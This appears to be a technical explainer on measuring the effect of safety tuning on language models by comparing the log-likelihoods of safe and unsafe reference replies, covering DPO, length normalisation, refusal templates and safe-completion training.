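# Likelihood Ratios Between Safe and Unsafe Replies as a Measure of Safety Tuning

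## What a model's reply probabilities are and how safety tuning changes them

A language model is a program that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible reply, including replies it would almost never write. Companies that build chat assistants put their models through safety tuning, which is further training that makes a model less likely to give harmful replies. They usually check the result by collecting replies and counting the harmful ones. A researcher can instead use the model's probabilities, dividing the probability of a safe reply by that of an unsafe reply to the same prompt. The researcher computes this ratio for the model before safety tuning (the base model) and after it (the tuned model). The change in the ratio measures how tuning affected the relative probability of the two replies.

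In statistics, a likelihood is the probability that a model gives to observed data, and a likelihood ratio is one such probability divided by another. Likelihood ratios suit language models because these models give the exact probability of any text.

### From tokens to whole replies

Models handle text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and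 "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The chain rule of probability leads from single tokens to a whole reply. Write x for the prompt and y for a reply of n tokens. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

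This sum is the log-likelihood of the reply. The last token should be the end-of-text token, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) set out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Without it, the product is the total probability of every reply that begins this way, rather than the probability that the model writes exactly this reply and stops.

Suppose someone asks a model how to embezzle money. The table follows two very short replies, "I can't" and "Fake invoices", with made-up probabilities.

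| Position | Safe reply | Probability | Log | Unsafe reply | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0.5 | −0.69 | Fake | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 2 | can't | 0.4 | −0.92 | invoices | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| 3 | (end) | 0.2 | −1.61 | (end) | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Whole reply | | 0.04 | −3.22 | | 0.0025 | −5.99 |

The safe reply is 16 times as probable as the unsafe one. The safe-unsafe log-ratio for the pair is the difference between their log-probabilities, −3.22 − (−5.99) = 2.77. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. Logarithms are necessary in practice because replies of ordinary length have very small probabilities. A reply of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is easier to handle as −208 nats.

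Longer replies have lower log-likelihoods because each additional token multiplies the reply's probability by another number below 1. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token, removes most of this effect by averaging. A lower perplexity means the text is more expected. The safe reply in the table has a perplexity of 2.9 and the unsafe one 7.4. A perplexity of 2.9 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

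### Scoring a text and sampling a reply

The same next-token distributions are used in two different operations. One is scoring, in which the researcher feeds the prompt and an existing reply into the model together and reads off the probability of each reply token, conditioned on the given text before it rather than on the model's own guesses. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing and describe it as part of how models are trained. Because the whole text is available from the start, one pass through the network covers every position. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses scoring in its experiments, summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in each prewritten assistant reply and averaging the sums over a dataset.

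To sample a reply, the program draws a token at random from the distribution, appends it, computes the next distribution and repeats until it draws the end token. The network therefore has to run again for each new token. Most systems also divide the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Log-likelihoods normally come from the unadjusted distribution, so they describe the replies that a model gives at a temperature of 1. A product that runs at another temperature will give unsafe replies at a somewhat different rate.

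A person or classifier, called the judge, must also label each sampled reply safe or unsafe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Two later papers use voting to guard against a judge's errors. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) takes the majority of nine classifications, and *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) takes the majority of three different classifiers. Researchers must also decide what counts as the reply. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* treats a response as safe only if both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content.

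Sampling replies can take much more computation than scoring fixed ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of test at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their sampled test of toxic language used 1,000 prompts and drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, so an automatic toxicity detector had to rate 25,000 texts per model. Their scored test had about two hundred pairs, or four hundred fixed replies. In the sampled test, models sometimes went on to write the user's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. These additions lowered the measured toxicity by more than the interventions under study did, so the researchers had to block them.

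Scoring saves even more computation over sampling when replies are rare. A reply with a log-likelihood of −20 nats appears about once in 500 million samples, yet scoring it takes no more computation than scoring a common reply of the same length. However, scoring cannot uncover an unsafe reply that nobody thought to write down.

### What safety tuning does to the probabilities

Developers usually tune for safety with some combination of supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). In supervised tuning, they adjust the model to raise the log-likelihood of good replies to example prompts. In preference training, someone marks one of two replies as accepted and the other as rejected, and the training raises the likelihood of the accepted reply relative to the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the prompt is a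 question about embezzlement, the accepted reply is a refusal, and the rejected reply advises the user to create fake expense reports. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a second model trained on people's choices rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more probable.

The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt sum to 1, so training can only make some replies more likely by making others less likely. Safety tuning works when the replies that become less likely are the unsafe ones. For example, a model with only two possible replies, one safe and one unsafe, might give them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 before tuning and 0.98 and 0.02 afterwards. The safe-unsafe log-ratio then goes from −0.85 to 3.89 nats, and the difference, 4.74 nats, is the tuning shift.

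The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more general measure of change. It is the average log-ratio between two models' probabilities, taken over replies sampled from the first model. In the two-reply example, the divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.3) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.7), or about 1.09 nats. With the base model first, it is 2.13 nats, because the average then gives more weight to the unsafe reply, where the two probabilities differ by the larger factor. Real models have infinitely many possible replies. As Amini and colleagues explain, nobody can compute the exact sum, so researchers estimate it from samples, and a simple estimate can be negative, although the true value never is.

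KL divergence is also used during training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracted a small multiple of it from the reward to discourage the model from drifting far from its starting point. As a measure of safety, KL divergence is limited because it shows how far the probabilities moved but not whether they moved toward safer replies. Training a model to answer everything in verse would also produce a large divergence. The safe-unsafe log-ratio does show the direction of the change, but it covers only two replies.

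### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

When only two replies are possible, the ratio of their probabilities determines the other quantities. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings, so three quantities become distinct. In the embezzlement example, suppose a judge who could read every possible reply would classify replies with a total probability of 0.7 as safe and the other 0.3 as unsafe.

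| Quantity | In the example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for one pair of texts | 0.04 / 0.0025 = 16 (2.77 nats) | Scoring two reference replies |
| Ratio of the totals for all safe and all unsafe replies | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 (0.85 nats) | Normally an estimate from samples and a judge |
| Unsafe-reply rate | 30% | Samples and a judge |

A reference reply is a fixed text whose likelihood the researcher computes, even if the model would never write it. The unsafe-reply rate is the probability that a judge labels a sampled reply unsafe. For a single prompt, this rate equals 1 / (1 + ratio of totals), so each can be calculated from the other. The ratio for one pair of replies determines neither. In the example, it makes the model look much safer than it is because the chosen refusal has a common wording and the chosen unsafe reply has a rare one. *Safety Instincts* (2025) found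 that tuned models' next-token distributions are more concentrated in refusals than in harmful replies, so these models may be prone to this pattern.

The ratio between the total probabilities of safe and unsafe answers is easy to compute only when the possible answers are very short. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) has a model judge a finished reply, adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Safe" as the verdict, does the same for "Unsafe", and takes the difference between the logs of the two sums. A question about embezzlement has too many possible safe replies to list this way.

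### The paired comparisons of 2021

Testing a model's values by scoring prewritten pairs of replies goes back at least to Askell and colleagues. They wrote about fifty comparisons for each of four categories: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other". Each comparison had a request and two replies, one of which the researchers considered better. They shared the set through BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) lists 221 comparisons in the final set: 59 for helpfulness, 61 for honesty, 58 for harm and 43 for other. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) describes a harm comparison in which the better reply is a refusal, with the assistant calling itself "strongly averse to violence and harm".

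A model passed a comparison if it gave the better reply a higher score, using a score that corrects for how probable each reply is without the request. Larger models did somewhat better even with no intervention. The researchers then put a long prompt before each request, consisting of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Accuracy rose, and larger models gained more. The harm category also improved, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. Next, they trained models to reproduce the prompt's effect without the prompt, by minimising a KL divergence, and found similar gains. These experiments compared the same pairs of replies before and after an intervention, though the intervention was mild compared with later safety tuning.

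The models scored best on honesty, yet they made things up when people talked with them. This is a reason for caution about the method, because a model can assign a higher probability to the honest one of two finished texts and still write a dishonest text itself.

The set soon became easy for models. In April 2022 Bai and colleagues reported that preference models, which learn from people's choices to rate replies, reached 86% on it, against a mean human score of 75%. By December Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, reported that current models scored well over 90%, and they wrote 217 harder comparisons. Part of this progress came with a change of task. *Constitutional AI* used ratings by preference models and multiple-choice questions, and *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) likewise showed the model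 both replies at once. Those formats test whether a model can recognise the better reply, which is weaker evidence of how likely it is to write one. The set is also small. With 58 harm comparisons, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. *FinGPT* (2023) tested several base models on a Finnish translation and found every difference between them within one standard deviation.

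The approach still had advantages. It needs no sampling and no judge at test time, because the people who write the pairs decide in advance which reply is safe. It also gives a graded number when counts of harmful replies are at or near zero. On 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues measured a harmful-reply rate of 68.6% for the pretrained Llama-2-7B and 0% for its tuned version, and rates of 85.4% and 2.1% for the pretrained and tuned versions of Gemma-7B. Zero out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, and two tuned models that both score zero look identical even if one is much closer to producing harmful replies.

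Accuracy on paired comparisons has a ceiling because it records only which reply is more probable. The underlying log-ratio is unbounded and responds smoothly to small changes in the model. *GradShield* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe during later training, relies on this smoothness. Its score is the logit of "I", a typical opening of a refusal, minus the logit of "Sure", a typical opening of a harmful answer. Both logits go through the same softmax, so the denominator cancels and the score is exactly the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The method uses this score because the share of successful attacks is not differentiable, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow.

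## Choosing the replies to score and the form of the ratio

To compare a model before and after safety tuning, a researcher has to choose safe and unsafe replies, then decide how to turn their token probabilities into a score. Either choice can change which reply scores higher.

### The log-ratio and the tuning shift

Write s for the safe reference reply to a prompt x, and u for the unsafe one. Under a model M, the safe-unsafe log-ratio is

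R(M) = log p_M(s | x) − log p_M(u | x)

It is positive when the model gives the safe reply the higher probability. The tuning shift is then

shift = R(tuned) − R(base)

This expression contains four log-likelihoods. Grouping them by reply instead of by model gives an equivalent form:

shift = log [p_tuned(s | x) / p_base(s | x)] − log [p_tuned(u | x) / p_base(u | x)]

The first term is the change in the safe reply's log-likelihood, and the second is the change in the unsafe reply's. In the earlier example with only two possible replies, the terms are log(0.98/0.3) = 1.18 and log(0.02/0.7) = −3.56 nats, and their difference is the shift of 4.74 nats. The second form also shows that most of the shift came from the unsafe reply becoming less likely.

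Anything that adds the same amount to a reply's log-likelihood under both models cancels out of the shift. Suppose the unsafe reply contains an unusual surname that lowers its log-likelihood by 12 nats under either model. The surname raises both log-ratios by 12 nats, so the difference between them does not change. The basic effect of length also cancels, since both models score the same tokens. A log-ratio from one model still includes these effects. Effects that differ between the models do not cancel. If tuning makes informal prose less likely in general, an informal reply loses likelihood whether it is safe or not, and the shift includes that loss.

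### The same quantity in preference training

One common form of preference training works by increasing the tuning shift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, usually shortened to DPO, which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of accepted and rejected replies, with no separate model to rate them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write out the quantity that DPO minimises. When the accepted reply is the safe one and the rejected reply the unsafe one, the loss for one pair is

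loss = −log σ(β × shift), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here β is a positive constant that the developer sets, and β × shift is called the DPO reward margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the shift is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, a shift of 20 nats gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Developers often start DPO from a model that has already had supervised tuning, and the margin then measures only the change since that point.

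Because of this identity, a large tuning shift on the pairs that a developer used for DPO shows only that the training reduced the DPO loss. A researcher needs pairs that the training did not include.

The theory behind DPO also gives a reason to compare two replies instead of tracking only one. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training for safety and helpfulness together, starts from the known solution for a perfectly trained model. In that solution, the change in a reply's log-likelihood equals its reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt and keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Nobody can compute this constant for a real model, but it is the same for both replies, so subtracting one reply's change from the other's removes it.

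What remains is a formula for the shift that perfect training would produce. Let q be the probability that a rater finds the safe reply more helpful than the unsafe one, and let C be a penalty that the developer subtracts from the reward of any unsafe reply. Rearranging the result of Nguyen and colleagues gives

ideal shift = [log(q / (1 − q)) + C] / β

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that nine in ten raters find the harmful answer more helpful, so q is 0.1. Without a penalty, the ideal shift is −22 nats, and training moves the model towards the harmful answer. With a penalty of 5, the ideal shift is +28 nats. Halving β doubles the ideal shift, so two developers who use the same data but different values of β can produce different shifts. The larger shift doesn't necessarily reflect a stronger preference for safety in the data.

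A positive shift can leave the unsafe reply ahead because the base model's log-ratio does not appear in the formula. If the log-ratio goes from −40 to −15 nats, the shift is +25, but the unsafe reply is still more than three million times as probable as the safe one. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive shift, and ranking accuracy is the share in which the tuned model gives the better reply the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the tuned model, not from the ratio of two models. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly. The shift can be positive even when the safe reply's own likelihood falls, an effect known as likelihood displacement, so researchers should report the log-ratios and both terms of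 the shift along with the total.

### Sum, mean or mutual information

So far the score of a reply has been its log-likelihood, a sum that falls with each extra token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that picking the answer with the highest sum may often mean picking the shortest one. This is a serious problem for safety pairs, because the safe reply is commonly a one-sentence refusal and the unsafe reply a page of instructions.

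The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. The difference between two such means is the log of the ratio of the replies' perplexities. *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) uses perplexity to compute an unsafe win rate, the share of prompts for which the unsafe reply has the lower perplexity. A mean per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. As *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out, two models could give every string the same log-likelihood and still produce different means. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem. It arises mainly when researchers compare models from different families, since a base model and its tuned version normally share a tokenizer.

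A third form compares the reply's likelihood after the prompt with its likelihood without the prompt:

I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

Here a is the reply and q is the prompt. The quantity is their pointwise mutual information, which is the amount by which the prompt raises the log-likelihood of the reply. To estimate P(a), researchers score the reply after an empty string or a neutral placeholder; *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, uses the word "Answer:". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommends a version of this correction for multiple-choice tests, because a model divides probability among different correct answers while the test lists only one of them. Askell and colleagues used mutual information for their paired comparisons and found that it made a significant difference to their results. They also found that it tends to help when replies differ greatly in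 length.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes dividing by length, which removes the bias towards short answers, from using mutual information, which removes the bias towards answers that are likely regardless of the question.

A made-up example shows how far the forms can disagree. The safe reply is a 15-token refusal, and the unsafe reply is a 200-token harmful answer. Under the base model, the refusal averages −1.2 nats per token and the harmful answer −0.8. Under the tuned model, the averages are −0.2 and −1.1. When a neutral placeholder replaces the prompt, the total log-likelihoods of the refusal and the harmful answer are −24 and −230 under the base model, and −12 and −262 under the tuned model.

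| Form of score | Base: refusal | Base: harmful | Base: log-ratio | Tuned: refusal | Tuned: harmful | Tuned: log-ratio | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −18 | −160 | +142 | −3 | −220 | +217 | +75 |
| Mean per token | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Mutual information | 6 | 70 | −64 | 9 | 42 | −33 | +31 |

Under the base model, the refusal scores 142 nats higher on the sum, but the harmful answer scores 0.4 nats per token higher on the mean. The refusal scores higher on the sum because it is 185 tokens shorter. All three forms of the ratio give a positive shift, which is a reason to trust the sign of a shift more than the sign of a single log-ratio.

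The sum is the right form for measuring how likely the model is to write exactly this text. It is also the only one of the three forms that corresponds to sampling. Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how anyone would sample from length-normalised likelihoods. A shift in the sum is the log of the factor by which tuning multiplied the odds of this refusal against this harmful answer. However, when a researcher averages over many prompts, the longest answers can dominate the result.

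The mean measures how predictable the wording is at a typical step, but it can hide an important change. Suppose tuning makes the first three tokens of the harmful answer, taken together, 1,000 times less likely and leaves the other 197 unchanged. The model now writes this answer a thousandth as often. The sum falls by 6.9 nats, but the mean falls by only 0.035, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

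Mutual information is a good measure of how strongly the reply depends on the prompt. In the table, the sum shifts by 75 nats and mutual information by 31. The remaining 44 nats of the shift also occur with the placeholder, so they come from refusals becoming more likely, and harmful texts less likely, regardless of the request. A researcher can use this split to look for a model that has started to refuse everything. However, mutual information is a poor way to rank the two replies when the refusal is a stock one. The same refusal fits any harmful request, so a particular request does little to raise its likelihood. A detailed answer contains many words that only this request makes likely, and their contributions add up. In the example, the harmful answer therefore has the higher mutual information even after successful tuning. The method also needs an extra scoring run for each reply, which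 *OLMES* avoids where it finds no strong reason for the correction.

Real models show the same dependence on the form of the score. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of four preference-tuned models on a set of general preference pairs. The models scored between 40% and 42% using sums, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 53% or 54% using means per token. Sums favor shorter replies, so they make models look worse on general preference data, where people usually prefer the longer reply, and safer than they are on safety data, where the preferred reply is often the shorter one. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) considers raw, length-corrected and prior-corrected scores and finds predictions based on them unreliable.

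### Who writes the reference replies

Reference replies can come from people, another model, or the base or tuned model itself. The source affects the result because every model gives higher probability to text that resembles its own.

Replies from people or other models differ from what either model in the comparison would typically write, and tuning can widen that difference. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compared a pretrained coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with its instruction-tuned version on several datasets of fixed replies, using 400 examples from each. The average log-likelihood fell from −171 to −235 nats (37%) on a set of harmful answers and from −137 to −184 nats (34%) on a set of ordinary helpful replies. The tuned model assigned lower probability to every dataset. Its next-token distributions were also narrower, which is consistent with instruction tuning shifting probability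 toward the model's own style and away from other styles.

A researcher who had scored only the harmful answers would have seen their log-likelihood fall by 64 nats and might have attributed this to safety tuning. Subtracting the change in a safe reply's log-likelihood removes the general decline that affects both replies, but only if the safe reply is similar in length and equally unfamiliar in style. Drift builds up over the length of a reply, so a 15-token refusal cannot correct for the drift in a 200-token answer.

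Replies sampled from the models under study avoid foreign style, but they tend to score better under the model that wrote them. The average of log [p_tuned / p_base] over many replies from the tuned model is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, which is never negative. If the replies come from the base model instead, the average is minus the KL divergence in the other direction, so it is never positive.

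The tuning shift can therefore mislead when each kind of reply is taken from the model that produces it most readily, with safe replies from the tuned model and unsafe ones from the base model. The safe replies will tend to gain likelihood and the unsafe ones to lose it, even if tuning had nothing to do with safety. In the earlier example of a model trained to answer everything in verse, the safe replies are in verse and the base model's unsafe replies are in prose. The tuning shift is then strongly positive, although the tuned model may be as willing to help with embezzlement as before.

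The remedy is to take both kinds of reply from the same model, or to take equal numbers of each kind from the tuned and pretrained models. The tuned model may give too few unsafe replies for this. The tuned Llama-2-7B that Qi and colleagues tested gave none, while its pretrained version gave plenty of both kinds. However, a pretrained model's harmless replies need checking, since some may be harmless only because they are off topic.

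Public preference datasets are another source of pairs, but the preferred reply is not always the safe one. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues use, raters marked which reply was more helpful, and separate labels record whether each reply is safe. For training, they swap the order of a pair when only the preferred reply is unsafe and drop the pair when both are unsafe. A researcher building pairs for measurement can also drop those in which both replies are safe, since they contain no safe-unsafe contrast.

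One pair of replies per prompt is weak evidence, whatever their source, because the wording of a reply directly determines its likelihood. Askell and colleagues at first wrote several paraphrases of their requests and dropped them after finding that large models were rarely confused by the variations, but that finding is only about how requests are worded. A researcher can combine several replies of each kind in two ways. Adding their probabilities before taking the log gives the log of the chance that the model writes any one of them. Averaging their log-likelihoods describes a typical text from the set. For three refusals with log-likelihoods of −3, −4 and −6 nats, the first method gives −2.7 and the second −4.3. The most probable reply dominates the first figure, and an odd or clumsy reply can lower the second.

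### Why refusals are easy to predict

After safety tuning, a model tends to phrase refusals in much the same way, which gives them a likelihood advantage over harmful answers that does not depend on length.

*Safety Instincts* measured this in 2025 with entropy, which describes how spread out a next-token distribution is. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. The researchers averaged it over the tokens of each reply, for four instruction-tuned models and 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safety tuning).

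| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

The entropy at a position is the expected negative log-probability of a token sampled there, so a sampled reply's mean log-likelihood per token is usually close to the negative of its mean entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean entropies correspond to perplexities of about 1.6 for safe replies and 3.2 for harmful ones. Dividing by length therefore does not remove the safe replies' likelihood advantage. The two groups overlap, since the gaps between them are 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations.

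*Safety Instincts* attributes the gap to repetition during safety training, when a model practises a few refusal templates many times and comes to concentrate its probability on them. The effect on a single pair can be large. Suppose a tuned model refuses a request 90% of the time, using 20 equally likely wordings, and otherwise gives one of a million equally likely harmful answers. Each refusal has a probability of 4.5%, and each harmful answer has a probability of one in ten million. The log-ratio for one pair is then 13 nats, but the log-ratio of the total probability of refusing to the total probability of a harmful answer is only 2.2 nats.

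Counts of opening words confirm that the templates are narrow. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies from two tuned models to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary prompts. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to the harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". The most common five-word opening among replies to ordinary prompts began only about 1% of them. In an experiment in *GradShield*, "I" was the most likely first token for every harmful prompt in two Llama models and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. This regularity makes it possible to base scores on the first token alone.

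A stock refusal has a very different likelihood before tuning. Zhang and colleagues computed the loss of a Llama-3-8B model on several kinds of reply to the same four harmful prompts, without training on any of them. The loss is the negative mean log-probability per token, so a higher loss means the text is less expected.

| Reply | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 1,200 |
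| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 850 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 74 |
| Safe reply written for the prompt | 1.23 | 3.4 |

The fixed refusal was almost as unexpected as a sentence unrelated to the request. When the researchers trained the model on fixed refusals, it reproduced them almost perfectly after roughly 100 steps, including on harmful prompts outside the training set. It learned the unrelated sentence just as quickly. The comparison used only four prompts, and Zhang and colleagues say that it does not separate the effects of length, relevance and familiarity. At 6.74 nats per token, a 15-token refusal has a log-likelihood of about −101 nats, so learning to recite it can move the safe term of the tuning shift by up to 101 nats. Learning to recite an irrelevant sentence raises that sentence's log-likelihood by as much. The model's behaviour has improved, since reciting a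 refusal is still refusing, but the size of the shift mostly reflects how unexpected the phrase was before training.

The opposite error occurs when the tuned model refuses in different words from the scored reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and found large differences in style. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A researcher who scored "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" across these generations would see its likelihood fall and could wrongly conclude that the newer models were less safe.

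### Matching the two replies

Pairing safe and unsafe replies that are alike in everything except safety reduces these problems. Length is the easiest property to match, but some ways of matching it distort the score. Cutting a harmful answer to its first 15 tokens makes it as short as the refusal, but the score then covers every reply that begins with those tokens, including replies that go on to refuse. Adding reasons and alternatives to the safe reply matches the lengths while keeping both replies complete.

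In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show how to produce controlled versions of a safe reply. They divide each reply into a refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They first use a large language model to edit every reply into a standard order, with one short refusal followed by at least two sentences of rationale. They then create versions with only the statement, only the rationale, or both, and move the statement to the middle or the end. Other versions either name the requested act or refer to it as "such a request". The editing changes as few words as possible.

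Kim and Kim built these versions as training data, but the same versions would work equally well as reference replies. If tuning produces a large shift for the version with a refusal statement and almost none for the rationale alone, most of the measured change concerns the wording of the refusal statement. A similar shift for both would be better evidence that tuning favours declining the request, however the reply is worded.

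In their experiments, a fixed opening affected the model's behaviour even when its words had nothing to do with refusing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model answered 71% of the questions in one test set after training on rationales alone, but only 39% after training on the refusal statement and rationale together. When they replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44%. In all three cases, it complied with 2% of requests in a standard set of harmful prompts.

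If the safe and unsafe replies begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same probabilities in both replies and cancel from the log-ratio under each model. The score then depends only on what follows the shared opening. This helps in checking whether a model favours safe content once it has begun to answer. It also discards any information about whether the model would begin to answer at all, which is much of what safety tuning changed in a model that normally refuses in its first few words. A model may therefore do well on pairs with matched openings and badly on pairs with natural openings, or the reverse.

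### Models that give partial, safe help

All of these methods assume that the safe reply is a refusal. Some developers now train models to help as far as they safely can. For these models, a stock refusal is a poor safe reference even when its length and style are well matched.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Supervised tuning first teaches the model to choose among three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests in full. When a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each reply is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

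The reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, so an unsafe reply gets zero and a bare refusal gets very little. Suppose a stock refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, general guidance scores 1 and 0.8, and a full harmful answer scores 0 and 1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0. If training followed the same formula as perfect preference training, with β at 0.05, the tuning shift would be 2 nats between the stock refusal and the harmful answer, and 16 nats between the general guidance and the harmful answer. The stock refusal would also become less likely relative to the general guidance. A researcher who used the stock refusal as the safe reply could therefore conclude that tuning had achieved very little.

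The paper contrasts GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Asked for technical details about igniting fireworks material, o3 answered one wording of the question in full. When a more suspicious wording asked for the same information, o3 said only that it was sorry and could not help. GPT-5 declined to give the specific figures and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. A reference refusal in o3's words would therefore suit o3 but not GPT-5. In a controlled experiment with two otherwise similar models, the one trained for safe completion was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its stock refusals could have become less likely at the same time. OpenAI is not alone in moving away from bare refusals. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals across 16 models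 went on to provide a safer alternative.

For these models, a better pair is two replies that give the same general guidance, one of which adds dangerous operational details. Writing such pairs requires knowing what the developer considers unsafe. Yuan and colleagues explain that under OpenAI's revised policy, a reply is judged by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm. The policy permits a broad overview of commonly known car-theft methods, for example, which a policy based on the nature of the request might have ruled out. If an older dataset labels that overview unsafe, tuning may raise its likelihood and so reduce the measured shift, even though the model is behaving as its developer intended. The revised policy still requires a courteous refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm. The safe reference therefore has to be partial help for ambiguous requests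 and a reasoned refusal for openly malicious ones.

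## Measuring a model before and after safety tuning

After choosing the reference replies and the form of the score, a researcher runs both replies in each pair through the base model and the tuned model, which makes four runs per pair. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the text around the reply, especially the markers that indicate whose turn it is in a chat model's input.

### The procedure

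1. Fix the prompts and the pairs of replies before scoring anything. Dropping awkward pairs after seeing their scores biases the average.
2. Put each prompt into the model's chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. The reference reply goes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
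3. Score both replies under each model, leaving the prompt's own tokens out of the sum.
4. Compute the safe-unsafe log-ratio under each model, and subtract the base model's from the tuned model's to get the tuning shift.
5. Report how much each reply's log-likelihood changed, as well as the shift.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) followed the second and third steps to compare several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They counted as the reply every token after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, including the marker that closes it. To check numerical precision, they computed the same log-probabilities with and without reusing stored intermediate results, and the two values agreed to within 0.1 nats on every token. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but errors of 0.1 nats in the same direction on every token of a 200-token answer would add up to 20 nats.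 Random errors mostly cancel, but a systematic difference between two programs may not, so it is safest to run both models with the same software and number format.

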